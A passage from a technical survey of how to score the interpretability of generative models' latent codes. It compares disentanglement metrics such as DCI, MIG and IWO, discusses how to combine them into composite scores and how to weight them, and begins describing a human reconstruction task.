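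A score should also stay the same when someone reorders the latent dimensions, flips their signs or changes their scales. This follows from Eastwood and Williams' definition of an ideal code, which contains the factors in any order, each multiplied by any nonzero number. *Enriching Disentanglement* (Zhang and Sugiyama, 2023) scores ten artificial codes, one of which appears to be a perfect code in the wrong order. That code scored 1.00 on DCI disentanglement, completeness and MIG, but only 0.05 to 0.74 on the paper's own modularity metrics, because these fix in advance which dimension belongs to which factor. Fixing the order makes sense for training with labels, but nobody can know the order in advance for an ordinary GAN. TPL fails the scale requirement because it moves every dimension from −4 to 4, whatever its usual spread.

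Mixing dimensions should lower the score. When Zhang and Sugiyama rotated a perfect code, MIG was 0.17 and DCI disentanglement 0.40, but the β-VAE score was still 0.96. Carbonneau and colleagues mixed neighbouring dimensions gradually and found that the β-VAE score stayed perfect even when every dimension contained two factors in equal parts. The β-VAE score's classifier could still identify each fixed factor by the pair of dimensions that changed least.

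### An entangled code with a perfect score

The FactorVAE score was meant to correct such weaknesses, but Sepliarskaia and colleagues give a code on which it fails completely. Three independent factors, $v_1$, $v_2$ and $v_3$, each follow a standard bell curve, and the code mixes all of them in every dimension:

$$\begin{aligned}z_1&=0.5v_1+0.4v_2+0.5v_3\\z_2&=0.4v_1+0.5v_2+0.5v_3\\z_3&=0.4v_1+0.4v_2+0.6v_3\end{aligned}$$

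The score links each fixed factor to the dimension whose variance falls furthest below its usual level. The usual variance of $z_1$ is $0.5^2+0.4^2+0.5^2=0.66$. Fixing $v_1$ removes the first term and leaves 0.41, or 62%. The same calculation for every factor and dimension gives these shares:

| Fixed factor | Left in $z_1$ | Left in $z_2$ | Left in $z_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $v_1$ | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
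| $v_2$ | 0.76 | 0.62 | 0.76 |
| $v_3$ | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.47 |

The lowest value is in $z_1$ for the first factor, $z_2$ for the second and $z_3$ for the third. The majority vote pairs them the same way and is always right, so the score is 1. Sepliarskaia and colleagues confirmed this with 10,000 training points, each from a batch of 128 samples.

The score depends only on which dimension varies least, not on how much less it varies than the others. Changing $z_1$ alone would change all three factors by similar amounts. DCI detects this. A linear predictor can recover each factor exactly, but only by combining all three dimensions, and the disentanglement calculated from its weights is about 0.07.

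Sepliarskaia and colleagues examined five metrics, and only MIG passed both of their tests. But they tested MIG only as a measure of completeness.

Mahon, Shah and Lukasiewicz (2023), in *Correcting Flaws in Common Disentanglement Metrics*, found a case in which MIG is too high even as a measure of completeness. Suppose one entry of W records whether a face has glasses. Two other entries each carry a plus or minus sign, and the signs differ exactly when the face has glasses. Neither sign alone contains any information about glasses, so MIG for glasses is perfect, even though the two signs together also determine whether the face has them. To detect this, Mahon and colleagues remove the entry that best matches the factor and train a network to predict the factor from all the others. If the network still succeeds, the remaining entries also contain the information. This duplication cannot occur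 in Z because its entries are independent, so if one entry determined glasses, the others would contain no information about them.

Mahon and colleagues also show that an improvement can lower a score. In their example, one dimension predicts both colour and shape with 75% accuracy and another is noise. If the noise dimension learns to predict shape with 70% accuracy, the code has moved closer to one factor per dimension. But the gap between the two dimensions in predicting shape shrinks, so MIG falls from 0.19 to 0.13.

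### Few images, long codes and missing factors

An interpretability score should not reward a generator for making blurred images or only a few kinds of images. Borji's list includes realism and variety as separate properties of a good GAN measure. Both matter for interpretability because a person can't edit a feature that the generator never produces.

A good score should not reward a generator that has collapsed and produces the same face for every code. Such a generator has a perceptual path length of 0, the best possible value. The separability formula also gives its best value, 1, because the labels are never uncertain. DCI and MIG are undefined for an attribute that never varies, so researchers would normally drop the attribute and the score would not suffer. TPL has a milder form of the same problem, since it gives better scores to blurred images. Researchers could reduce the problem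 by fixing the list of attributes before looking at the generator and by reporting image quality and variety alongside the score.

Comparing Z, which has 512 dimensions, with the much larger style space requires a score that works for codes of different lengths. One test is to add dimensions that do nothing. This raises completeness, for the reason given earlier, but does not change DCI disentanglement or MIG.

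DCI disentanglement depends on the number of factors, because that number is the base of its logarithm. A dimension that controls two factors equally scores 0.37 if there are three factors in total and 0.80 if there are 31, the number of attributes that Wu and colleagues used for StyleGAN2. If they applied the formula unchanged, their score of 0.75 for the style space corresponds to a typical dimension that matters equally for 2.4 attributes. Their scores of 0.54 for W and 0.31 for Z correspond to 4.9 and 10.7 attributes. These counts are easier to interpret than the scores, and they make the style space look further from perfect.

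The logarithm can also make DCI too strict. Sepliarskaia and colleagues consider a code with 11 factors in which each dimension has 80% of its importance on one factor and 2% on each of the other ten. Most people would call this well organised, but its disentanglement score is only 0.6.

A score should also cover the whole model. If only the best dimensions are good, replacing the rest with noise will hardly change a score that overlooks them. Sepliarskaia and colleagues give a code with two dimensions and the importance matrix

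$$R=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0.01&0.09\end{pmatrix}.$$

The first dimension has a disentanglement of 1 and a weight of 91%, and the second has a disentanglement of 0.53 and a weight of 9%. The weighted average is therefore 0.957, even though the code contains almost nothing about the second factor. A separate measure of informativeness would reveal this. For the same reason, Ridgeway and Mozer pair their modularity score with a score for how easily the factors can be predicted.

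Carbonneau and colleagues recommend reporting every factor separately, because one very poor factor and a general weakness can produce the same average. A score for a GAN should also include the failures, which are tempting to leave out. Wu and colleagues found single channels for 16 of 26 facial attributes, and an average over only those 16 would make their generator seem much better than it was.

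### Stability, cost and people

Repeating the calculation should give nearly the same result. Carbonneau and colleagues computed each score from 100, 1,000 and 10,000 samples and compared the results with those from 100,000. For most scores, 1,000 samples gave a fair estimate. But DCI with a random forest and the FactorVAE score could be off by about 0.03 even with 10,000 samples. InfoGAN's 0.01 lead over β-VAE in disentanglement, reported earlier, is therefore too small to be meaningful without repeated runs.

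The choice of predictor can matter much more. In one of their tests, every factor is copied into four dimensions. Completeness is 0.4 with a forest but 1.0 with a lasso, which uses one copy and ignores the other three. Scores based on mutual information don't need a predictor, but they usually require sorting values into bins. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, for example, uses 20 bins and 10,000 samples for its modularity score. If a dimension records its factor perfectly but along a steep curve, equal-width bins put most samples in the middle and lose information. Zhang and Sugiyama's nonlinear code was perfectly disentangled but had a MIG of 0.88 for a similar reason.

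Scores also vary between training runs, so comparing two architectures requires training several generators of each and scoring each one repeatedly.

A good score should require little computation. Borji lists this property, and Carbonneau and colleagues include it among their practical considerations. A reasonable test is whether the score is fast enough to compute for every saved version of a generator during training, as Karras and colleagues did with path length. DCI with a random forest was by far the slowest score that Carbonneau and colleagues implemented, mainly because the forest needs tuning, but they still consider it the best all-round choice.

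Borji also asks that a score agree with human judgement and with people's rankings of models. To test this, one would rank a set of generators by score and by how people judge or use them, then compare the rankings. This test is harder to run convincingly than it sounds, and none of the other criteria can replace it.

### Does each factor need its own dimension?

Requiring that mixing lower the score conflicts with another idea of what makes a code good. A rotated code still contains the factors, and they still vary along perpendicular lines, but those lines are at an angle to the axes.

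Mahon and colleagues defend the strict view that each factor should have its own dimension. They point out that people usually inspect a model by changing one dimension at a time, which is informative only if individual dimensions have meanings. If a factor may occupy any group of dimensions, someone has to find the group, and a code with 512 dimensions has 22 million groups of three. Knowing what a group does also doesn't explain what each dimension in it does.

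Ridgeway and Mozer want each dimension to carry at most one factor, but allow a factor to use several dimensions. This suits circular properties such as a teapot's viewing angle, and a network may learn more easily if it doesn't have to find the shortest possible code. Carbonneau and colleagues agree and add that many useful properties, such as the lighting of a scene, combine position, colour, intensity and more. Their test with four angles, each recorded as a sine and a cosine, shows that scores differ greatly depending on whether they allow a factor to use several dimensions. DCI disentanglement with a random forest is 1.0, completeness is 0.7 and MIG is 0.

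Geyer, Torcinovich and colleagues (2024) go further in *Measuring Orthogonality in Representations of Generative Models* and reject the requirement that factors follow the axes. They compare two codes for circles that vary in size and shade. In the first, the factors are perpendicular to each other but diagonal to the axes, and the code can represent every combination of size and shade. In the second, one factor follows an axis but the two are not perpendicular, and the code cannot represent the largest light circles or the smallest dark ones. The usual metrics score the second code higher, although the first is more useful for predicting size and shade.

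Their alternative first finds the directions that matter for each factor. A network projects the code onto fewer and fewer dimensions, each time dropping the one that helps least in predicting the factor, and the rise in error gives that dimension's weight. Importance-weighted orthogonality (IWO) then compares the directions of two factors, $j$ and $k$:

$$\mathrm{IWO}(j,k)=1-\sum_{l,m}\sqrt{\alpha_l^{(j)}\alpha_m^{(k)}}\,\big(b_l^{(j)}\cdot b_m^{(k)}\big)^2$$

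The $b$ are directions of length 1 and the $\alpha$ are their weights. If each factor has one direction and the two directions meet at an angle $\theta$, IWO is $1-\cos^2\theta$, which is 1 for perpendicular directions and 0 for identical ones. A related measure, importance-weighted rank (IWR), is higher when a factor needs fewer directions.

In one test, each of five factors depended on its own two dimensions of a ten-dimensional code. Randomly rotating the code lowered DCI disentanglement from 0.99 to 0.21 and completeness from 0.69 to 0.15, while IWO stayed at 0.98 and IWR at 0.69.

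Geyer and colleagues then took 2,160 codes from VAEs and trained three kinds of model to predict the factors from them. They measured how strongly each score correlated with the models' accuracy. The table shows these correlations averaged over six types of VAE.

| Model that predicts the factors | DCI disentanglement | MIG | IWO | IWR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.66 |
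| Logistic regression | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.66 | 0.49 |
| Neural network | 0.08 | −0.06 | 0.43 | 0.28 |

IWO does much better for logistic regression and the neural network, which can combine dimensions freely. DCI disentanglement does better for the random forest, which splits on one dimension at a time. A person with one slider for each dimension also works with one dimension at a time. The experiment is good evidence that the usual scores undervalue codes for machine use, but it did not involve people reading the codes.

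Geyer and colleagues reply that one can rotate an orthogonal code onto the axes once some factor values are known, which is the step Eastwood and Williams rejected. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether the person using the code will have labels.

### What this means for directions found after training

The strict view is hard to defend for a GAN's input space because, given the rotation problem, a low score for single entries may be a poor measure of how well the generator separates the factors. Eastwood and Williams concede a similar point for simple linear data, where their disentanglement and completeness scores depend on an arbitrary rotation and only informativeness remains valid. In the style space, however, it makes sense to ask what a single entry does, because each entry scales one channel and the network processes the channels separately before combining them.

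People often edit images by moving codes along directions, such as those found by Voynov and Babenko, rather than by changing individual entries in either space. One can apply the strict view to these directions by treating each as a new dimension and requiring it to control one factor. The resulting score depends on both the generator and the search that found the directions, so a better search could raise it without any change to the generator.

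Many published scores measure an encoder as well as the generator. *Disentangled Representations from Non-Disentangled Models* (2021) proposes extracting disentangled codes from a trained StyleGAN2, which avoids training many generators with different settings. *Learning Disentangled Representation by Exploiting Pretrained Generative Models* (2021) reports MIG and DCI for such codes and treats these scores as an indirect measure of the latent directions. The survey *Disentangled Representation Learning* (2022) points out that the codes lie in a space produced by an encoder, not in the generator's latent space. A high MIG for the codes therefore doesn't mean that any entry of $z$ or $w$ is interpretable.

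The view of Geyer and colleagues suits directions better, but their score, IWO, depends on the scale of the dimensions. Suppose two perpendicular factors run at 45 degrees to the axes of a two-dimensional code. Stretching one axis threefold lowers IWO from 1 to 0.36, even if the generator undoes the stretch and every image stays the same. This is a problem in W, which has no preset scale, so anyone who computes IWO there has to choose one.

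Long codes also make a high IWO easy to get. Two random directions have an average IWO of 0.67 in three dimensions and 0.998 in 512, so we should expect directions in W to be nearly perpendicular by chance. Calculating IWO also takes a lot of computation, because it requires training a small network for every number of dimensions and every factor, or nearly 16,000 networks for W and 31 attributes. Geyer and colleagues allow for dropping several dimensions at a time, which would reduce the number of networks.

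For someone who edits images, it seems reasonable to require that each direction change only one factor, and to check this by moving codes along it. Requiring the same of each raw entry of a code seems too strict outside the style space.

### The criteria side by side

The table's entries for DCI, MIG and the fixed-factor scores (β-VAE and FactorVAE) rely largely on tests by Carbonneau and colleagues and by Zhang and Sugiyama. The other entries mostly follow from how each score works. "Partly" means a score meets the criterion only in some cases or in one version. Unit matching is the method used in GAN Dissection.

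| Criterion | DCI, forest | MIG | Fixed-factor scores | Unit matching | Separability | Path length and TPL | IWO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed range, meaningful ends | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | Yes |
| Unchanged by order, sign and scale | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Path length only | Not scale |
| Falls when dimensions are mixed | Yes | Partly | Not reliably | Probably | No | TPL only | Not for rotations |
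| No reward for few or blurred images | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | No | Partly |
| Comparable across code lengths | Disentanglement only | Yes | Partly | As a share of units | Partly | Partly | No |
| Stable across seeds, samples and settings | Partly | Partly | Partly | Little tested | Partly | Little tested | Partly |
| Covers the whole model | Only with informativeness | Listed factors | Listed factors | Listed concepts | Listed attributes | No | Listed factors |
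| Affordable | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Short codes only |
| Agrees with people | Little tested | Little tested | Little tested | Partly | Little tested | Little tested | Little tested |

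## Combining coefficients into one score

None of the scores in the table above meets every criterion, so it is natural to combine several of them. The result is a composite score, a single number for one trained model that draws on several coefficients. Suppose a researcher has measured DCI's three coefficients for two generators, with informativeness expressed as accuracy so that higher is always better:

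| Model | Disentanglement | Completeness | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| B | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 |

Model A's dimensions match the factors well, but its codes hold little information about those factors. Model B is mediocre in every respect. Which model gets the better composite score depends on how the researcher puts the coefficients on a common scale, averages within each one, merges them and weights them.

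### What researchers do now

No composite score for the interpretability of a trained GAN seems to be in wide use. Researchers usually report several coefficients side by side. *Generative Adversarial Transformers* (2021), for example, reports disentanglement, completeness, informativeness and modularity for its own generator and its competitors. A pretrained segmentation network measures the factors, which are the areas that classes such as cubes, spheres and floor cover in each of 1,000 images. The paper concludes that its generator is more disentangled than the others. When the coefficients rank the generators differently, readers have to decide which one matters most.

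Some published scores already combine a few quantities. Separability multiplies 40 terms, one for each attribute, and the torus paper mentioned earlier multiplies DCI disentanglement by the share of factors that the code covers. Another score for GANs combines image quality, variety within and between classes, and the quality of a latent space. But this latent space belongs to separate networks that analyse the finished images, so the score is of little use for judging whether anyone can read the generator's own code. Its developers tested it on nine kinds of GAN trained on handwritten digits.

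In *GILBO*, Alemi and Fischer (2018) compute a single score without combining coefficients. The score is a lower bound on the mutual information between latent codes and images, which they interpret as the complexity of the description the model has learned. They computed it for 800 GANs and VAEs on each of four datasets. It cannot replace a composite of interpretability coefficients, because rotating the latent code can change its interpretability but leaves the mutual information unchanged.

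### Putting the coefficients on one scale

DCI disentanglement ranges from 0 to 1, with higher scores being better, while separability ranges from 1 to about a trillion, with lower scores being better. The two scores can't be meaningfully added without a common scale.

The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008) describes the standard ways to put coefficients on a common scale, which come from the ranking of countries. Min-max scaling subtracts the lowest value in the comparison and divides by the range, so the worst model gets 0 and the best gets 1. Standardisation subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation. Other methods replace each value with its rank or its distance from a fixed reference point.

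These methods can give very different results for the same data. The table shows two of them applied to Karras and colleagues' separability scores, which are reversed so that higher is better.

| Generator and space | Separability | Min-max, all five | Min-max, without the last | Fixed scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Style-based, 8-layer mapping network, W | 3.79 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| Traditional, 8-layer mapping network, W | 6.52 | 0.98 | 0.61 | 0.93 |
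| Style-based, no mapping network, Z | 9.88 | 0.96 | 0.13 | 0.92 |
| Traditional, no mapping network, Z | 10.78 | 0.96 | 0.00 | 0.91 |
| Traditional, 8-layer mapping network, Z | 170.29 | 0.00 | – | 0.81 |

With all five rows, one extreme value pushes the other four together at the top of the scale. Without that row, the four spread over the whole scale, although their raw values haven't changed. In a composite score, separability would therefore hardly distinguish the four if the extreme row is included, but could decide their order if it is left out.

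The last column uses a scale that does not depend on which generators are compared. Separability is the exponential of the total uncertainty about 40 attributes, so its logarithm recovers the total. Dividing this by the largest possible total, $40\ln 2$, and subtracting the result from 1 gives the values in the column. But these values lie close together, and a coefficient's influence in an average depends on its spread as well as its assigned weight. Separability would therefore have little influence if averaged with a coefficient that varies from 0.2 to 0.9.

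Min-max scaling and standardisation give each coefficient a similar spread, even when the differences in a coefficient are unimportant. Wu and colleagues' predictors were about equally accurate for W and the style space. If a researcher compared only these two spaces, min-max scaling would turn even a tiny gap in accuracy into a gap of 1. It would do the same to the gap in disentanglement, where the scores were 0.54 and 0.75.

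Locatello and colleagues' data show a related problem with standardisation. On Cars3D, a dataset of rendered cars, the training method and its setting together explained 69% of the variance in DCI disentanglement but only 4% of the variance in the β-VAE score. The random seed accounted for the rest in both cases. Standardising gives both scores the same spread, so in a comparison of training methods, the β-VAE half of an average would add almost only variation between seeds.

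Coefficients also differ in the value they give to a useless code. *Latent Verse* (Alafrange, Friedman and colleagues, 2026) computed three measures of clustering for simulated codes with no cluster structure. The silhouette score was 0.01 and the normalised mutual information was 0.0007, but cluster learnability was 0.23, because guessing among five classes already scores 0.20. Averaging the three would give 0.08, mostly due to chance.

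The same adjustment could change the comparison of A and B. Suppose guessing gives an informativeness of 0.3. On a scale where chance is 0 and perfection is 1, A's informativeness is 0 and B's is 0.5. Both arithmetic means are then 0.60, whereas before the adjustment A's was 0.70 and B's was 0.65.

### Averaging within a coefficient

Most coefficients are already averages, but not all over the same things. In Locatello and colleagues' implementation, MIG averages over factors. So does the separated attribute predictability (SAP) score, which measures the gap in accuracy between the two dimensions that best predict a factor. Modularity averages over latent dimensions with equal weights, while DCI disentanglement weights each dimension by its importance.

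The choice of weights matters when a code has unused dimensions. Suppose five of ten dimensions control one factor each and score 1, while the other five do almost nothing and score 0.2. The equal-weighted average is 0.6, but the importance-weighted average is close to 1. A user who has one slider per dimension might find 0.6 fairer, since half the sliders are useless. For the 9,088 entries of StyleGAN2's style space, an equal-weighted average would mostly describe entries that nobody would choose to edit.

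An average over factors depends on how finely the list divides them. If nine of 40 attributes describe hair and only one describes glasses, hair counts nine times as much. The OECD handbook describes the same effect for countries, where a topic with more indicators gets more weight even though all indicators are weighted equally. Averaging the hair attributes first would give hair and glasses equal weight, but someone then has to decide which attributes belong in each group.

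### Four ways to merge

The table below applies four rules to the original scores of models A and B. The last column gives the weight on informativeness at which the ranking of the two models reverses, when the remaining weight is split equally between disentanglement and completeness.

| Rule | Model A | Model B | Ahead | Order reverses at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 0.70 | 0.65 | A | 0.42 |
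| Geometric mean | 0.62 | 0.65 | B | 0.30 |
| Minimum | 0.30 | 0.65 | B | – |
| Average rank (lower is better) | 1.33 | 1.67 | A | 0.50 |

**The arithmetic mean** lets strength in one respect make up fully for weakness in another, at a constant rate. With equal weights, a gain of 0.1 in disentanglement cancels a loss of 0.1 in informativeness, however low informativeness already is. If informativeness has weight $w$, model A scores

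$$0.9(1-w)+0.3w=0.9-0.6w,$$

while B always scores 0.65. They are equal at $w=5/12$, and B is ahead for any larger weight.

**The geometric mean** is the cube root of the product of the three coefficients. It also lets high coefficients compensate for a low one, but the lower the weak coefficient is, the more the others must rise to offset a further drop. Raising A's informativeness from 0.3 to 0.4 lifts its geometric mean from 0.62 to 0.69, while raising its disentanglement from 0.9 to 1.0 lifts it only to 0.65. Either change raises the arithmetic mean by 0.03.

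The handbook illustrates the difference with two imaginary countries. One scores 21, 1, 1 and 1 on four indicators, and the other scores 6 on all of them. Both have an arithmetic mean of 6, but their geometric means are 2.14 and 6. The handbook calls the geometric mean an in-between solution because high scores still offset low ones, but less than they do in an arithmetic mean. The geometric mean also gives whoever is responsible for the score a greater incentive to work on the weakest area.

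The geometric mean is sensitive to small errors in coefficients near zero. A rise in one coefficient from 0.01 to 0.02 increases the composite by 26%, as much as a rise from 0.5 to 1. The smaller rise could easily be noise, because DCI's sampling error with a random forest can exceed 0.01. A single zero also makes the composite zero. If A and B alone were min-max scaled, each would have a zero on at least one coefficient, so both geometric means would be 0.

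**The minimum** scores a generator by its worst coefficient alone, so higher values on the others can't compensate. It also tends to be too low when the coefficients are noisy, because it favors those that errors have lowered. If each of B's coefficients had an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.03, its expected minimum would be about 0.625 instead of 0.65.

**Averaging ranks** ignores the size of the differences. A is first on two coefficients and last on one, and would still be ahead even if its informativeness were 0.01. The method's advantages are that it needs no common scale and outliers have no special effect.

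Ranks also depend on the other models in the comparison. Suppose the researcher adds model C, with 0.6, 0.6 and 0.5, and model D, with 0.5, 0.5 and 0.4. Both are worse than B on every coefficient, but they beat A on informativeness, which moves A from second place to fourth on that coefficient. A's average rank becomes 2.00 and B's stays at 1.67, so B is now ahead.

The handbook also describes a method that compares models in pairs. For each pair, the method adds up the weights of the coefficients on which each model is better. It then looks for the complete ranking that agrees best with all these comparisons. The handbook recommends such methods when strength in one respect should not offset weakness in another. With equal weights, A still beats B by two coefficients to one, because this rule also ignores how far behind A is on informativeness. It therefore protects better against a single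 outstanding value than against a very poor one. Computation also grows quickly with the number of models, since ten models can be ranked in 3.6 million ways.

An arithmetic mean is valid only if the amount of one coefficient a person would give up for another does not depend on the values of the rest. The handbook calls this strong condition preference independence, and DCI's coefficients probably violate it. If a code contains almost no information about the factors, it hardly matters whether each dimension encodes one factor or several, so disentanglement is worth more when informativeness is high. This is a reason to multiply disentanglement by informativeness, or to require a minimum level of informativeness before considering anything else.

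Completeness is different because good disentanglement can partly make up for a low score. Someone who finds a factor spread over three dimensions can move all three together along a direction. No single rule for combining scores seems right for all three coefficients.

### Weights and double counting

The handbook calls weights value judgements, whatever method produces them. Equal weights are value judgements too, although they can hide the lack of a reason for choosing them. In an arithmetic mean, weights determine how much one coefficient must rise to offset a fall in another, and do not directly measure importance. If disentanglement has twice the weight of completeness, completeness must rise by 0.2 to offset a fall of 0.1 in disentanglement.

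The choice of weights can change a ranking considerably. The handbook ranks 23 countries by a technology index with eight indicators. South Korea is fifth with equal weights but second when people set the weights by comparing the indicators in pairs. The pairwise method puts more than 20% of the weight on each of two indicators, technology exports and university education, and South Korea does well on at least one of them. The weight of patents varies from 9% to 17% depending on the method.

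Equal weights can also count one property twice. If two coefficients with weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ measure the same property, that property has a total weight of $w_1+w_2$. In the comparison of A and B, one could say that disentanglement and completeness both measure how well dimensions match factors, while informativeness measures something else. If each of these two properties gets half the weight, A scores 0.60 and B scores 0.65. On this view, A led in the simple average because the match between dimensions and factors was counted twice.

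Adding MIG to the three DCI coefficients would make this worse. Since MIG is in effect another measure of completeness, completeness would have half the weight in an equal-weighted average of the four.

A high correlation between two coefficients may indicate double counting but does not prove it, because redundancy also depends on what they measure. In the handbook's example, the share of firms that use the internet and the share that have a website had a correlation of 0.88 in 2003. These might still be separate aspects of how firms adopt technology, and each might deserve its full weight.

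Locatello and colleagues compared six disentanglement metrics on the more than 12,000 VAEs they trained. All except modularity were correlated with one another, strongly on dSprites and two of its variants and mildly on the other four datasets. The β-VAE and FactorVAE scores were especially closely correlated, as were MIG and DCI disentanglement. If the two metrics in each pair measured the same property, an equal-weighted average of all six metrics would give each of those properties a third of the weight, and modularity and SAP a sixth each.

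In Zhu and colleagues' figures for dSprites, the FactorVAE score had rank correlations of 0.72 to 0.82 with the other three supervised scores. These are high enough for double counting to matter, but the scores could still rank many individual models differently.

Such disagreement makes it harder to choose a good training setting. In Locatello and colleagues' trials, the choice succeeded 80.7% of the time when the metric and dataset stayed the same, and 62.6% of the time when only the metric changed. A random choice would succeed about half the time, so changing the metric removed more than half of the advantage over chance. The 62.6% figure averages over all pairs of metrics, including those with modularity, so it probably understates the agreement between close pairs such as MIG and DCI.

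Statistical methods such as factor analysis can derive weights from the correlations. They give little weight to an indicator that correlates weakly with the others, in this case modularity. That might be justified, because modularity can be high for dimensions that contain only noise. But these methods use only the correlations, so they would also give little weight to a valid measure of a property that the other indicators miss. The weights would differ between datasets, since the correlations do.

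Sepliarskaia and colleagues say the metrics correlate imperfectly because researchers designed them to capture different characteristics. Even though the metrics differ, their average could still be too high, because Mahon and colleagues show that entangled codes can score highly on the common ones. Averaging often works well when errors are independent, but it can't correct scores that are all too high.

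Coefficients computed from the same importance matrix also share errors. Labelling errors like the lipstick classifier's can lower disentanglement and completeness together. If two coefficients each have a standard error of 0.03, averaging them reduces it to 0.021 when their errors are independent, but only to 0.028 when their errors have a correlation of 0.8.

### Fitting the weights to people

Researchers could instead collect human judgements of many generators and choose the weights that make the composite agree best with them. The judgements could be ratings or results on a task such as the one in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction* (Ross, Chen and colleagues, 2021), which is designed to measure how well people understand a generative model's latent code.

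Asking people directly how important they find disentanglement would probably not work. The handbook makes this point about indicators in general and describes conjoint analysis as an alternative. People choose the scenarios they prefer from several, each with its own indicator values. A statistical model then estimates how the probability that a scenario is preferred changes with each indicator, and these rates of change become the weights. The method needs a large sample of people, each of whom may have to make many choices.

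With GANs, having too few generators would be a bigger problem than having too few raters. If a thousand raters judge the same five generators, there are still only five composites to fit, however precise the average ratings are. Correlated coefficients make fitting even harder, because few generators are high on one and low on the other.

A rough calculation shows how many generators are needed to estimate the weights. If two coefficients matter equally, have a correlation of 0.8 and together explain 75% of the variance in average ratings, each weight is about 0.46 when all variables are scaled to a standard deviation of 1. Estimating each weight with a standard error of 0.1 would take about 70 generators, compared with 25 if the coefficients were uncorrelated. The study by Voynov and Babenko, one of the few with both automatic scores and human ratings, has 12 combinations of dataset and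 type of direction. Under the same assumptions, 12 cases would give a 95% confidence interval from about −0.1 to 1.0, which includes zero, so they would be too few to show that a coefficient matters.

Researchers could train fewer generators by deliberately modifying the ones they have. Rotating two dimensions of a well-organised code lowers disentanglement and completeness, copying a factor into a second dimension lowers only completeness, and letting random noise outside the code control a factor lowers informativeness. One trained generator could thus yield dozens of versions in which the coefficients vary more or less independently. Weights fitted to these versions might not carry over to generators that are entangled in more natural ways.

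Collecting the judgements remains slow. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Mechanistic Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, describe the need for human evaluation as the obstacle to measuring how interpretable units in vision networks are, and propose an automatic measure. Fitting the weights to an automatic measure would be faster, but theirs is not for GANs, and the composite score would reproduce its mistakes. *Toward a Visual Concept Vocabulary for GAN Latent Space* uses human annotators to find out which concepts the directions in a GAN's latent space represent, partly because nobody knows how well label-free methods agree with what people notice.

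The weights can also be fitted to a target other than human judgement, such as performance on a classification task. Mahon and colleagues trained classifiers on codes for some combinations of properties, such as blue squares, blue circles and yellow squares, and tested whether the classifiers could recognise an unseen combination, yellow circles. Higher disentanglement scores predicted better results, and Mahon and colleagues' own two metrics were the best predictors. Weights fitted to this test would suit someone who wants codes for machine learning, but someone editing images might need quite different weights.

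### Is one number worth having?

Jeong, Liu and Berger (2022), in *Interactively Assessing Disentanglement in GANs*, object to single-number scores because they hide where and how a method fails. They move three generated faces along a "youth" direction in StyleGAN. The first face changes only in age, but the second's smile also changes and the third loses its glasses. An average over many faces would not show these differences.

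If the direction changes a classifier's glasses score by 0.9 in one face out of three and doesn't change it in the others, the average change is 0.3, the same as if every face had changed by 0.3. An editor who knew about the first pattern could use the direction safely on people without glasses. If a direction adds a smile to half of the faces and removes one from the other half, the average change can be zero.

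Jeong and colleagues therefore built a visual tool that keeps the faces separate. For each latent code, the tool removes the component along the direction being tested, so that every sequence of images starts from a comparable neutral point, then takes equal steps both ways along that direction. Attribute classifiers score each image, and the tool fits a straight line to each attribute's scores. The slope shows how the attribute changes, and $R^2$ shows how steadily. The tool then groups faces whose attributes change in similar ways. A user can judge whether a direction changes few attributes (distinctiveness), whether it does the same for every code (consistency) and whether a person can name the change (informativeness, in a different sense from DCI's).

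The objection applies equally to each coefficient and to the combined score, since disentanglement is already an average over thousands of images. Combining the coefficients loses more information, because a reader who sees only 0.70 cannot tell that A has an informativeness of 0.3.

Recent tools also score properties separately. Alafrange and colleagues describe LatentVerse, software that evaluates embeddings, the lists of numbers that a network computes from its input. It tests them for clustering, disentanglement, expressiveness (how concentrated the useful information is), predictive value and robustness to noise. For disentanglement alone, it reports the DCI scores, MIG, SAP and total correlation (a measure of dependence between dimensions) without merging them. The main examples are biomedical. In one, they predict a rare diagnosis, pulmonary hypertension, from embeddings of heart scans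 and electrocardiograms. Accuracy is high for every predictor because most patients don't have the condition, but the scans are more useful than the electrocardiograms on a measure that corrects for this.

LatentVerse can also have a language model summarize each report. The summary is easier to read than a table, but it also gives the results unstated weights, because the reader will be influenced by which result comes first or is called strong.

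Tools that judge the images themselves are also becoming more detailed. LanSE (2025) breaks images down into more than 5,000 visual patterns described in words, and people agreed with 93% of the descriptions. This lets it evaluate particular aspects of generated images, such as physical plausibility. It measures the quality of a generator's output, but not whether anyone can understand the latent code.

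The usual reply to these objections is that people have to choose. Someone who trains 50 generators and can use only one needs to rank them, and a training program that saves the best version needs a number to compare. Without a published composite, readers of a table of coefficients still weigh them, but privately and perhaps differently each time. The handbook takes a similar position. It accepts that there is no objective way to set weights, but says this does not make composites invalid, provided that the whole process is transparent and the constructor tests how robust the result is.

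However, a complete ranking is often unnecessary. Models C and D score worse than B on every coefficient, so a researcher can drop them whatever the weights. The researcher could also set a minimum for informativeness and image quality before comparing anything else. Weights are then needed only to compare the remaining models, such as A and B.

For these, we can report how much the result depends on the weights. With the arithmetic mean, A is ahead of B when informativeness has less than 5/12 of the weight. If every division of the weight among the three coefficients is equally likely, this happens in 66% of cases. Someone who mainly wants to know what each slider does can choose A, and someone who needs the code to control most of what varies in the images can choose B.

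## Testing whether people can use the latent dimensions

If we choose model A for its sliders, we assume that people find a disentangled code easier to use. A human-task score tests this directly by measuring how well people perform a task that should be easier if they understand the model. Ross and colleagues designed such a task, called interactive reconstruction, and compared people's results with DCI and MIG scores.

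### Rebuilding a target image

The program draws two random codes and shows the image that the model makes from each. One image is the target. The other changes as the participant moves sliders, one for each latent dimension. The participant solves the question by bringing the two images within a set distance of each other, and can skip it after trying for 30 seconds (45 for handwritten digits).

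For dSprites, the dataset of simple white figures on black, the distance between images $x$ and $x'$ is

$$d(x,x')=\frac{\sum_i|x_i-x'_i|}{\sum_i\left(|x_i|+|x'_i|\right)},$$

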